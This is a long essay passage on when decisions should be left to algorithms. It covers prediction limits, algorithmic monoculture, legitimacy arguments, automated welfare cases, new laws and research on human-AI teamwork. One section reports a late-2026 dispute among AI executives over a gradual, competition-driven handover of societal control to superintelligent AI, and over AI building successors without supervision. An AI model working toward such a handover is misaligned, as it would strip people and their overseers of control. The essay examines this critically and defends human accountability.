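The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) that complex algorithms excel in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, such as chess. He thinks simple rules and human judgement often do better where the future may not resemble the past.

His favourite example of a failure is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from what people typed into Google's search engine. It missed the swine flu of 2009, which began in spring, when flu is usually rare. Google revised the software, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Gigerenzer and colleagues later found that a much simpler rule made better predictions. The rule was to predict that the share of doctor visits due to flu would be the same as in the most recent available data.

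By 2026, algorithms could do far more than this account might suggest. Driverless cars handled traffic in several cities, a task very unlike a board game, although Waymo limited its cars to areas it had prepared for. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpoge said that Anthropic's assistant Claude had helped him find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a *Scientific American* report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid.

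But mathematics, however difficult, is about as stable and well defined as a subject can be. The rules of proof will be the same next year, and a computer can check each step. Gigerenzer's claim was about stability, not difficulty, so a brilliant proof doesn't refute it.

Predicting people's lives is a better test. In a 2020 study, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams detailed data on more than 4,000 families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four inputs. Software has improved a great deal since then, but data collected by age nine still can't include a divorce or layoff that happens later.

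One reply is that people can't predict these events either. To justify deference, an algorithm only has to predict better than they do, and Meehl's formulas often beat professionals at predicting human behaviour. This seems right, but it supports simple formulas at least as much as complex ones. It also assumes that someone keeps checking the algorithm's accuracy. If New York's courts started sending text-message reminders, for example, a risk score from 2013 would overestimate how many defendants fail to appear, and the courts might keep jailing people who would now show up.

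### One error repeated many times

Human decision-makers often make different mistakes, while every copy of a program makes the same ones. Suppose a creditworthy woman applies to five banks, and the loan officer at each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose all five banks buy the same software, which refuses only 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants. Each bank makes far fewer mistakes, but 1 in 20 creditworthy applicants can't get a loan from any of the five.

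This example is exaggerated, because loan officers often share the same prejudices. But Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved a related result about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Even if an algorithm is more accurate than any single employer's judgement, employers as a group can make worse hires when they all use it, because they lose the benefit of independent opinions. The principle that everyone should use the procedure most likely to decide well can therefore fail when everyone follows it.

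Defenders reply that shared errors are easier to find and fix. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. Minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both had misjudged how it would move. Waymo then updated the software across its fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers. But such repairs don't always work the first time. In late 2025, the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

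Crashes are at least easy to notice. If five banks wrongly refuse a woman a loan, she cannot show that she would have repaid it, so the error may never appear in anyone's data. The reply works well for driverless cars but much less well for loans and bail. Regulators could require banks to use different models, but that would abandon the idea that everyone should defer to the single best one.

### The dispute of November 2026

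In late 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, adapted his October lecture at Harvard into *The Silent Consensus*, an essay OpenAI published in November. According to a note at the top, the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

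Ball asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than human competitors can, even when those competitors use AI. If people only slowed the company down, its owners would be strongly tempted to hand over control. Competition would then push other companies to do the same, until people no longer directed the economy. This could happen even if the argument for deference fails, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI *ought* to decide.

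Ball uses "silent consensus" to mean the industry's tacit expectation that something like this will happen. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He rejects the consensus, arguing that its adherents would have expected systems as capable as today's to have caused far more unemployment by now, but he admits that he could be wrong. In *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, The Harvard Salient criticizes him for never giving a compelling account of why human primacy is worth defending.

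An Axios article published on 25 November, *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026), cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article described this as the worldview that critics attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

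Mills also quoted Amodei's argument, from a February interview, that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. She reported his view that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Neither remark amounts to a proposal that AI should govern.

Amodei denied the reported view the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to get better or faster decisions. He says the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He therefore rejects the principle that people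 should be governed by whichever procedure decides best.

He said the article confused this with automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expects such automation to save many lives, but would consider limits where it threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors without meaningful supervision. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's (2026) *Newsweek* article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

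The rivals' statements are hard to tell apart from Amodei's. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in early November that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress in AI. At a conference later that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that he wanted companies to guard against accidental as well as intentional handovers, and to take account of competitive pressure.

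Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post a few days before the Axios article that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and he thinks avoiding a handover will probably require the whole industry to change course. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length.

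Some people openly defend a handover, at least under ideal conditions. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reports that the blogger Scott Alexander would ask an AI with godlike intelligence and benevolence to arrange the universe as it saw fit. But assuming perfect benevolence means assuming that the system already has the right objective, which is among the hardest things to establish about any real system.

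Amodei's distinction between automating a task and governing people explains why someone can welcome driverless cars and oppose rule by AI. Its implications for the decision systems that governments already use are less clear. Predicting whether a defendant will return to court is a specific task, and software may well do it better than a judge. But jailing him because of that prediction is also an exercise of state power over a person, and he may reasonably want more from the state than an accurate forecast.

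## The argument that some decisions must stay with people

If a court jails a defendant because of a forecast, he may accept that the forecast is accurate and still ask what gives the state the right to jail him. Those who think some decisions must stay with people usually start from that question.

The argument for keeping some decisions with people is that anyone with the power to jail a person or cut off her income owes her reasons that she can examine and, if they are bad, contest. Some algorithmic decisions come without such reasons, because the software is secret or because nobody can follow how it reached its result. On this view, those decisions lack legitimacy, however accurate they are.

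### Knowing better and the right to rule

The central point comes from the philosopher David Estlund's criticism of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Some people may well know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. A dietitian may know far better than her neighbour what he ought to eat, which gives him a good reason to ask for her advice but doesn't entitle her to decide what he eats. Amodei relied on the same point when he compared rule by AI with autocracy.

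Raz might agree about the dinner, but he would have to say that when choosing one's own food, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Estlund doesn't need this exception, because he holds that better results don't confer a right to rule.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher (2016) modelled an argument about algorithms on Estlund's. By "algocracy" he means a situation in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in and understand public decisions. Many critics worry that these systems are hidden from the public. Danaher thinks it is at least as serious a problem that people may be unable to understand them.

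A government can end secrecy by publishing its software, but that may not make the software easier to understand. Suppose a benefits office released all the millions of numbers its scoring system uses. A claimant could look up any of them and still not recognise a reason for refusing her claim, so she would have nothing to dispute.

Danaher considers two responses, resistance and accommodation, and doubts that either would succeed without endangering other things people value. The bail study shows fairly clearly how resistance could do harm, since a court that refuses to use any software it can't understand may jail people it would have released with better predictions. Accommodation means living with the systems while trying to keep people involved, but people who can't understand a decision hardly take part in it just by being present.

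In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) thinks Danaher's argument is too simple. In his view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its own obligations to the public. He adds that algorithms don't seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards people use to judge human governments may not apply to them.

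Volkov's first point improves the argument because it explains why opacity is harmless in a spam filter, whose users have no particular right to an explanation, but serious in a benefits office. His second point is less convincing. Even if software has no obligations, the office that uses it does, and if it owes claimants an explanation, it breaks that obligation by buying a system it cannot explain.

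### Two welfare cases

A decision without reasons can harm the person it affects, as a case from West Virginia shows. A 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities was living in her family home with support from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. A private contractor then began using its own algorithm to set her funding, which fell from $130,000 to $72,000, and she could no longer stay in the home.

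She sued, arguing that the state had denied her due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal (2022) reports that the court agreed. The contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm considered or explained the plaintiff's result. The court concluded that this created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary and mistaken decisions.

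When an automated decision goes wrong, the fault may lie in the software, in the rule it applies, or in the lack of an effective way to challenge the result. In West Virginia, outsiders could not tell whether the software had miscalculated or had correctly applied a harsh rule. The court did not need to know, because its objection, as Katyal describes it, would have applied even if $72,000 was the right amount. A right of appeal alone would not have been enough, since the woman would not have known what to dispute.

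Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the government gradually removed human review of the notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry that reported in 2023, to establish who was accountable.

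Even if the government had kept the reviewers, they would have needed the authority to question the rule itself, or at least to report that the same complaint kept coming up. Reviewers who only check that each notice follows the rule will approve every notice that follows an unlawful rule. More reliable software would also not have been enough, because a debt that the state has no right to collect is unlawful however consistently a computer calculates it.

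The West Virginia case supports the demand for reasons, which better software could in principle meet. Robodebt also raises the question of who is accountable for a decision, which software could not settle even if it explained its decisions perfectly.

### The non-delegable core

Engin and colleagues build their proposal on this second concern. They argue that a state cannot legitimately delegate certain decisions to an algorithm, however capable it becomes. They call these decisions the "non-delegable core" and include any decision that does one of the following:

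- determines someone's fundamental rights
- exercises coercive power
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgement about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance.

The argument depends on a distinction between being answerable and being accountable. An algorithm can be answerable, in that people can log its outputs, inspect its logic and audit its performance. An accountable agent is also responsible for how it uses authority, and others can punish, remove or overrule it. Only people and their institutions can be accountable, so the chain of authority behind a decision has to end with a person.

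Engin and colleagues make this argument while leaving open whether people judge better than machines. They contrast their view with Weizenbaum's, which they take to rest on computers' lack of compassion and wisdom. On their view, a benefits office whose software makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers could still have to leave some decisions to the caseworkers.

A person must take part in making the decision, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards isn't enough. Engin and colleagues also expect this requirement to become harder to meet as software improves. The better a system performs, the less anyone can usefully second-guess it, and an official who always defers to it has in effect delegated the decision.

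One objection is that people have already decided when they write the rules that the software follows. Engin and colleagues reply that the decisions in question are those that no rule can settle in advance. People who write a rule have not decided a case if it has features they never imagined.

This reply works well for the last item on the list but not for all the others. A speeding fine is an exercise of coercive power, yet the rule behind it is about as specific as a rule can be. The minister who approved the speed cameras can defend them in parliament and lose her job over them. Having a police officer present at every fine would seem to add little. Taken literally, the proposal would forbid automatic speeding fines, which seems too strong.

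Engin and colleagues leave others to work out where the boundary lies in areas such as criminal justice, immigration and welfare. Their proposal is most convincing where several of the criteria apply at once. Taking a child from her parents, for example, is coercive and very hard to undo, and the decision depends on details of the family that no rule could anticipate.

Engin and colleagues also recognise a kind of harm that a person deciding each case would not prevent. Katyal describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which officials in Pennsylvania used to help decide which families needed child welfare services. Black families were more likely to have been referred to the authorities, sometimes over events as innocuous as a missed doctor's appointment, so they were likely to be overrepresented in the tool's data. A caseworker could consider each family carefully and still miss this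 pattern. For such harms, Engin and colleagues require an institution that continuously monitors results across the whole population and has the power to correct them.

### Biased officials, tired officials and voters

Critics of the argument point out that officials are opaque and biased too. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the British medical school's program discriminated because it had copied human selectors. An official may also decide on instinct and make up a respectable reason afterwards.

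An official's stated reason is useful even if it doesn't describe what went on in her head, because she has committed herself to it. Suppose she says she refused a claim because the claimant missed an interview. He can prove that he attended, or show that she excused others who didn't. A tribunal can decide whether her reason was good enough without knowing her motives. Defenders of human decision-making therefore don't have to claim that officials are transparent.

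But this reply also favours some software. A table that scores claimants on income, rent and number of children provides the same kind of reason, and does so every time. Many of the simple formulas that Meehl compared with professionals' judgement would probably provide one too, while a system with millions of learned weights might not. A government that takes the demand for reasons seriously may therefore have to accept a slightly less accurate formula because people can challenge it.

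A more capable system might give better reasons than a tired official. Engin and colleagues consider this kind of objection the strongest to their argument. They concede that well-designed software can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest, but reply that these gains improve what the system does without settling who is accountable for it.

This is a large concession, because if a system states its reasons and a claimant can check and challenge them, the argument that exercising power requires giving reasons no longer counts against using it. Only the argument from accountability remains, and people who find it weak should be willing to let the system decide, provided an official or minister takes responsibility for the results.

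The reasons given would have to be the ones that produced the decision, though. Suppose a scoring system rejects a claim, and an assistant then writes a letter explaining why. The claimant could refute the whole letter without changing the score. An official can also write a misleading letter, but a tribunal that rejects her reasons can order her to decide again without them. It can't have a claim rescored in the same way if nobody knows what the scoring system relied on.

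A harder objection is that the public might vote to delegate such decisions. If legitimacy comes from the people, a parliament should be able to authorise software to decide benefit claims, just as it authorises officials. Someone who overrides that choice in the name of democracy seems to be claiming to know better than the voters, and Estlund said that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to rule.

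One reply is that consent requires understanding. Engin and colleagues think that people who cannot understand or influence a system only appear to consent to it, because they have no alternative. This is true of some systems, but it cannot be a complete answer, because voters don't understand monetary policy in much detail and few people conclude that central banks are illegitimate.

A better reply is that a majority can give up its own claims but not everyone else's. In the United States, courts generally defer to legislatures on economic regulation, but look more closely when prejudice may have kept a minority from protecting itself through politics. Katyal argues that automated decisions need similar scrutiny, since a system built on unrepresentative data can disadvantage a minority without anyone voting for it. On this view, most voters may give up their own right to know why the software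 made its decisions, but they cannot give up that right for a woman who has just lost her income.

Engin and colleagues argue that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents later generations from contesting it, which would also limit what voters can delegate. A parliament could try out a scoring system for three years, keep the staff who could replace it and publish the results, leaving the next parliament free to choose. If it instead dismissed the caseworkers and built every other service around the software, its successors might have no practical way to reverse the decision.

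### Which decisions the argument covers

The argument is strongest when the state does something severe to a particular person and the case depends on judgement. Examples include jailing a defendant before trial, deporting someone, removing a child from their family and, probably, stopping a disabled woman's care. Here, an official with real authority should make the decision, give reasons for it and answer for it. The official may still use software for advice if they weigh the case themselves.

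Routine decisions under clear rules are different. Software could calculate a pension from a published formula without violating anyone's right to reasons, as long as the pensioner can see the calculation and get a person to correct it. The argument also doesn't apply to much of what software does well, such as filtering spam or braking for a pedestrian, because nobody is exercising authority over anyone. Engin and colleagues add that refusing to use a capable system can also fail the public, if the system would have served people materially better.

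Investigations are harder to classify. Katyal borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Aziz Huq between a state using AI to choose whom to investigate and using it to replace a judgement about the case. The first use can harm people, though it seems less serious because an official still has to find something wrong. Someone whom the software selects for a tax audit every year bears a real burden even if the auditors always clear her, and she may never learn why she keeps being selected.

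Private companies are another difficult case. A bank doesn't govern its customers, and a customer it refuses can try another. But if every bank uses the same software, or if an employer can end someone's livelihood because of a score, the difference from state power is rather small. Many existing laws reflect this by protecting people against companies as well as governments.

### Human decisions in law

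Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The UK kept a version of this rule after leaving the EU. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an organisation could make such decisions only to enter into a contract with the person, when authorised by law, or with the person's explicit consent.

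These exceptions allow a good deal of automation. They also treat a person's agreement as a justification, although an applicant who needs the loan or the job may have little choice. The rule therefore falls well short of reserving a core set of decisions for people.

The meaning of "alone" also matters, because the rule would protect almost nobody if one glance from an employee were enough to make a decision human. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, looks for *meaningful* human involvement. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that these employers did not realise this or know which safeguards they should have had in place. By the regulator's standard, the bank clerk who confirms every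 score within ten seconds probably isn't meaningfully involved.

The UK has meanwhile moved towards allowing more automation. The bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act proposed to stop restricting solely automated decisions to three circumstances and generally allow them if the people affected could comment, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said that the Act and the government's commercial focus had "decimated people's protections", according to Computer Weekly.

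A right to complain has advantages, since most people whose claims succeed don't need a human reviewer. But it works only for people who know software was involved and have the time and confidence to object. The West Virginia case suggests they also need to know the reasons for the decision.

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It will apply from 1 July 2027 (California Legislature, *SB 947*, 2026). In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion.

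An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in the file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot fire her based on the software's output. The employer must also tell employees in writing when it relied primarily on software to discipline or fire them, and describe the data it used about them if they ask.

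The law has some weaknesses. It doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects lawsuits over the word. The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that the software used, so if the timecards are wrong, she may repeat the mistake. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company could easily afford, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. But once someone shows that an employer used software in the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer has the records.

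California also lets workers accept more automation through collective bargaining. Their union and employer can agree to waive these requirements if the contract does so explicitly and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another California bill, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

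The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, concluded in September 2026 that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its report, describes systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. People often don't know that AI has affected them, which makes it hard to seek a remedy.

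The committee wants stronger rules on automated decisions. It says that merely having a "human in the loop" is not enough, and Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) explains that the committee meant reviewers who lack the information or independence to scrutinise a result properly. This is close to the philosophical argument, since a reviewer who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can't examine them or pass them on. Whether reviewers with information and independence actually catch errors is a separate, factual question.

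The committee also proposes a new law with obligations that increase with the risk. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that systems posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Some uses would be illegal, such as inferring people's emotions or influencing them subliminally. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain what they use it for.

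The committee suggests the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the duties of developers and users. That law also matches obligations to the level of risk. Engin and colleagues criticise this approach because it imposes obligations regardless of whether regulators can enforce them. For enforcement, the committee proposes a single independent regulator with power to punish violations, but the regulator would still need staff who can tell whether a company's explanation of its software is true.

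Not everyone thinks the UK needs a new law. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee the challenges AI poses for privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That assessment does not cover the committee's other concerns, which include discrimination and the right to a remedy.

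The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond to the report. By 1 December it had not done so, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for countries to unite behind the principle that people must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that his main concern was advanced AI that could build its own successors, though a person can lose her benefits because of a decision made by much simpler software.

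## What happens when people work alongside algorithms

Many laws assume that an official who keeps the final say over a decision will use software for advice. Engineers and economists often favour this arrangement because a person and a machine together might do better than either alone. Hundreds of experiments now provide evidence on whether they do.

### From Fitts's list to the Turing Trap

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were advising the US government on air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines were better at reacting quickly, repeating routine tasks and calculating. A designer could then give each task to whichever did it better.

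Parts of the list are now out of date. Recognising patterns was in the human column, but software now reads scans and identifies faces. Comparing people and machines task by task still seems sensible, but the comparison needs updating as the machines change.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of America's early computing research, wanted a closer partnership between people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he described recording how he spent his working day and finding that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding data and plotting graphs. He proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most things, but that the partnership might last anywhere from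 ten to five hundred years before then.

Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries that machines built to imitate people will replace them, and that workers who are no longer needed will lose the bargaining power to claim a share of the wealth. He argues that workers remain indispensable when machines help them do new things rather than imitate them. He thinks engineers, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to replace workers, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

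Brynjolfsson's argument would hold even if people working with machines were no more accurate than machines alone. But a company that finds its staff make the machines' results worse has a strong reason to remove those staff, so the proposal is more likely to last if people and machines work well together.

### When an override helps

The caseworker who overrode 150 benefit decisions increased the number of errors because fewer than half of those decisions had been wrong. If a more careful reviewer overrode only 60 of the same software's 1,000 decisions, and 25 of those 60 were wrong, the reviewer would correct 25 errors but introduce 35, so the total would still rise from 100 to 110.

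In general, if she overrides *n* decisions and the system was wrong in a share *p* of them, the number of errors changes by *n*(1 − 2*p*). Errors fall only if *p* is more than half. Here *p* is 25 out of 60, or about 42 per cent.

This reviewer does harm even though she is about four times better than chance at finding errors. If she had picked decisions at random, only 10 per cent of her overrides would have landed on errors. Her task also gets harder as the system improves. To do more good than harm, she has to be more than five times better than chance when the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and more than fifty times better when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

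The threshold of one half is right only if all mistakes are equally bad. If a benefits office considers it four times worse to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one, its reviewers should overturn a refusal whenever the chance that it was wrong is above one in five. They should stop a payment only when the chance that it was wrong is above four in five. An office can therefore defend overriding more readily in claimants' favour, but only if it has decided how much worse one mistake is than the other.

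### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

People often follow a machine when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students perform a simulated flying task. Some used only gauges, which were always right, while others also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those with only the gauges. Some also followed the aid's wrong instructions although the gauges contradicted them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls missing the problem an omission error and following the wrong instruction a commission error.

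Similar things happen outside the laboratory. Green reports that police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they really were. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a plainly wrong match. A column in The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly self-driving car run into an object on the road.

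Yet people also reject good advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. One task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. Participants who first saw the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. In a follow-up study, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

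Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated a quantity, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than other people. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the advice less than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

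These findings are fairly consistent with each other. People seem to trust an unfamiliar algorithm, lose that trust when they see it fail, and rate their own judgement higher than a stranger's. Overriding an algorithm well requires recognising when a particular output is wrong, and none of these tendencies depends on whether it is. Someone can therefore go from too trusting to too suspicious without getting better at finding errors.

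### Combinations compared with people and machines alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) provides the broadest evidence on joint performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

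People working with AI did better than people alone, a fairly large gain (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured result should have used only the better of the two.

The average combines a gain and a loss. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the same type of participant did several tasks with AI advice. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Each review is either fake or genuine, so for every hundred reviews, people must have overridden four more correct AI answers than incorrect ones. At identifying birds,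 people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but it is a problem for oversight, because organisations mostly buy software for tasks that it does better than their staff, and those are the tasks where staff are worst at correcting it.

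In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are only about that arrangement. The comparison also puts the human-AI pairs at a disadvantage, because it sets them against whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone in each experiment, and that higher score is partly luck. The pairs did better on creative tasks, such as writing or making images, than on decisions, but the evidence was too uncertain to establish that they beat the better of the two alone.

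In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They used AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

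Only 171 of those results included the AI working alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the evidence. The researchers personally checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that their agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually test models that are no longer the best available. Still, the pattern has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of experiments and has persisted with better AI, which, if anything, makes it harder for a person to contribute.

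### Cognitive surrender

An AI assistant gives advice in fluent sentences with reasons, which may make the advice harder to question than a score. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. This is close to deference, but the person may not notice she is deferring.

The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, while the others could consult ChatGPT if they wanted. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

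People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone.

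In later experiments, Shaw and Nave either set a 30-second time limit or paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done. Neither change eliminated the pattern. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the harm. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided, so many who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure of the damage, and it is still considerable. Because the assistant was right about half the time, people who had it did slightly better overall than those who did not.

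When the assistant was wrong half the time, about 73 per cent of the answers people overrode were wrong. Suppose people had treated an assistant that was right 95 per cent of the time the same way. Out of 1,000 answers, they would have rejected about 10 of the 50 wrong ones and about 69 of the 950 right ones, more than doubling the number of errors. People would probably learn to trust a better assistant more, but then they would catch even fewer of its mistakes.

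Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, since deferring to a more accurate system is sometimes the best policy. They also make the much larger claim that AI has become a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that they consider it as influential as the other two in decisions today. Experiments with seven trick puzzles can't establish that claim, but they do show that people who are able to solve a puzzle and free to disagree with an assistant often don't check its answer.

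### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A person who checks the software well today may lose that ability after years of relying on it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

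Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the software was on some days and off on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, did all the examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in health care, told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse as they come to depend on AI.

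But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything.

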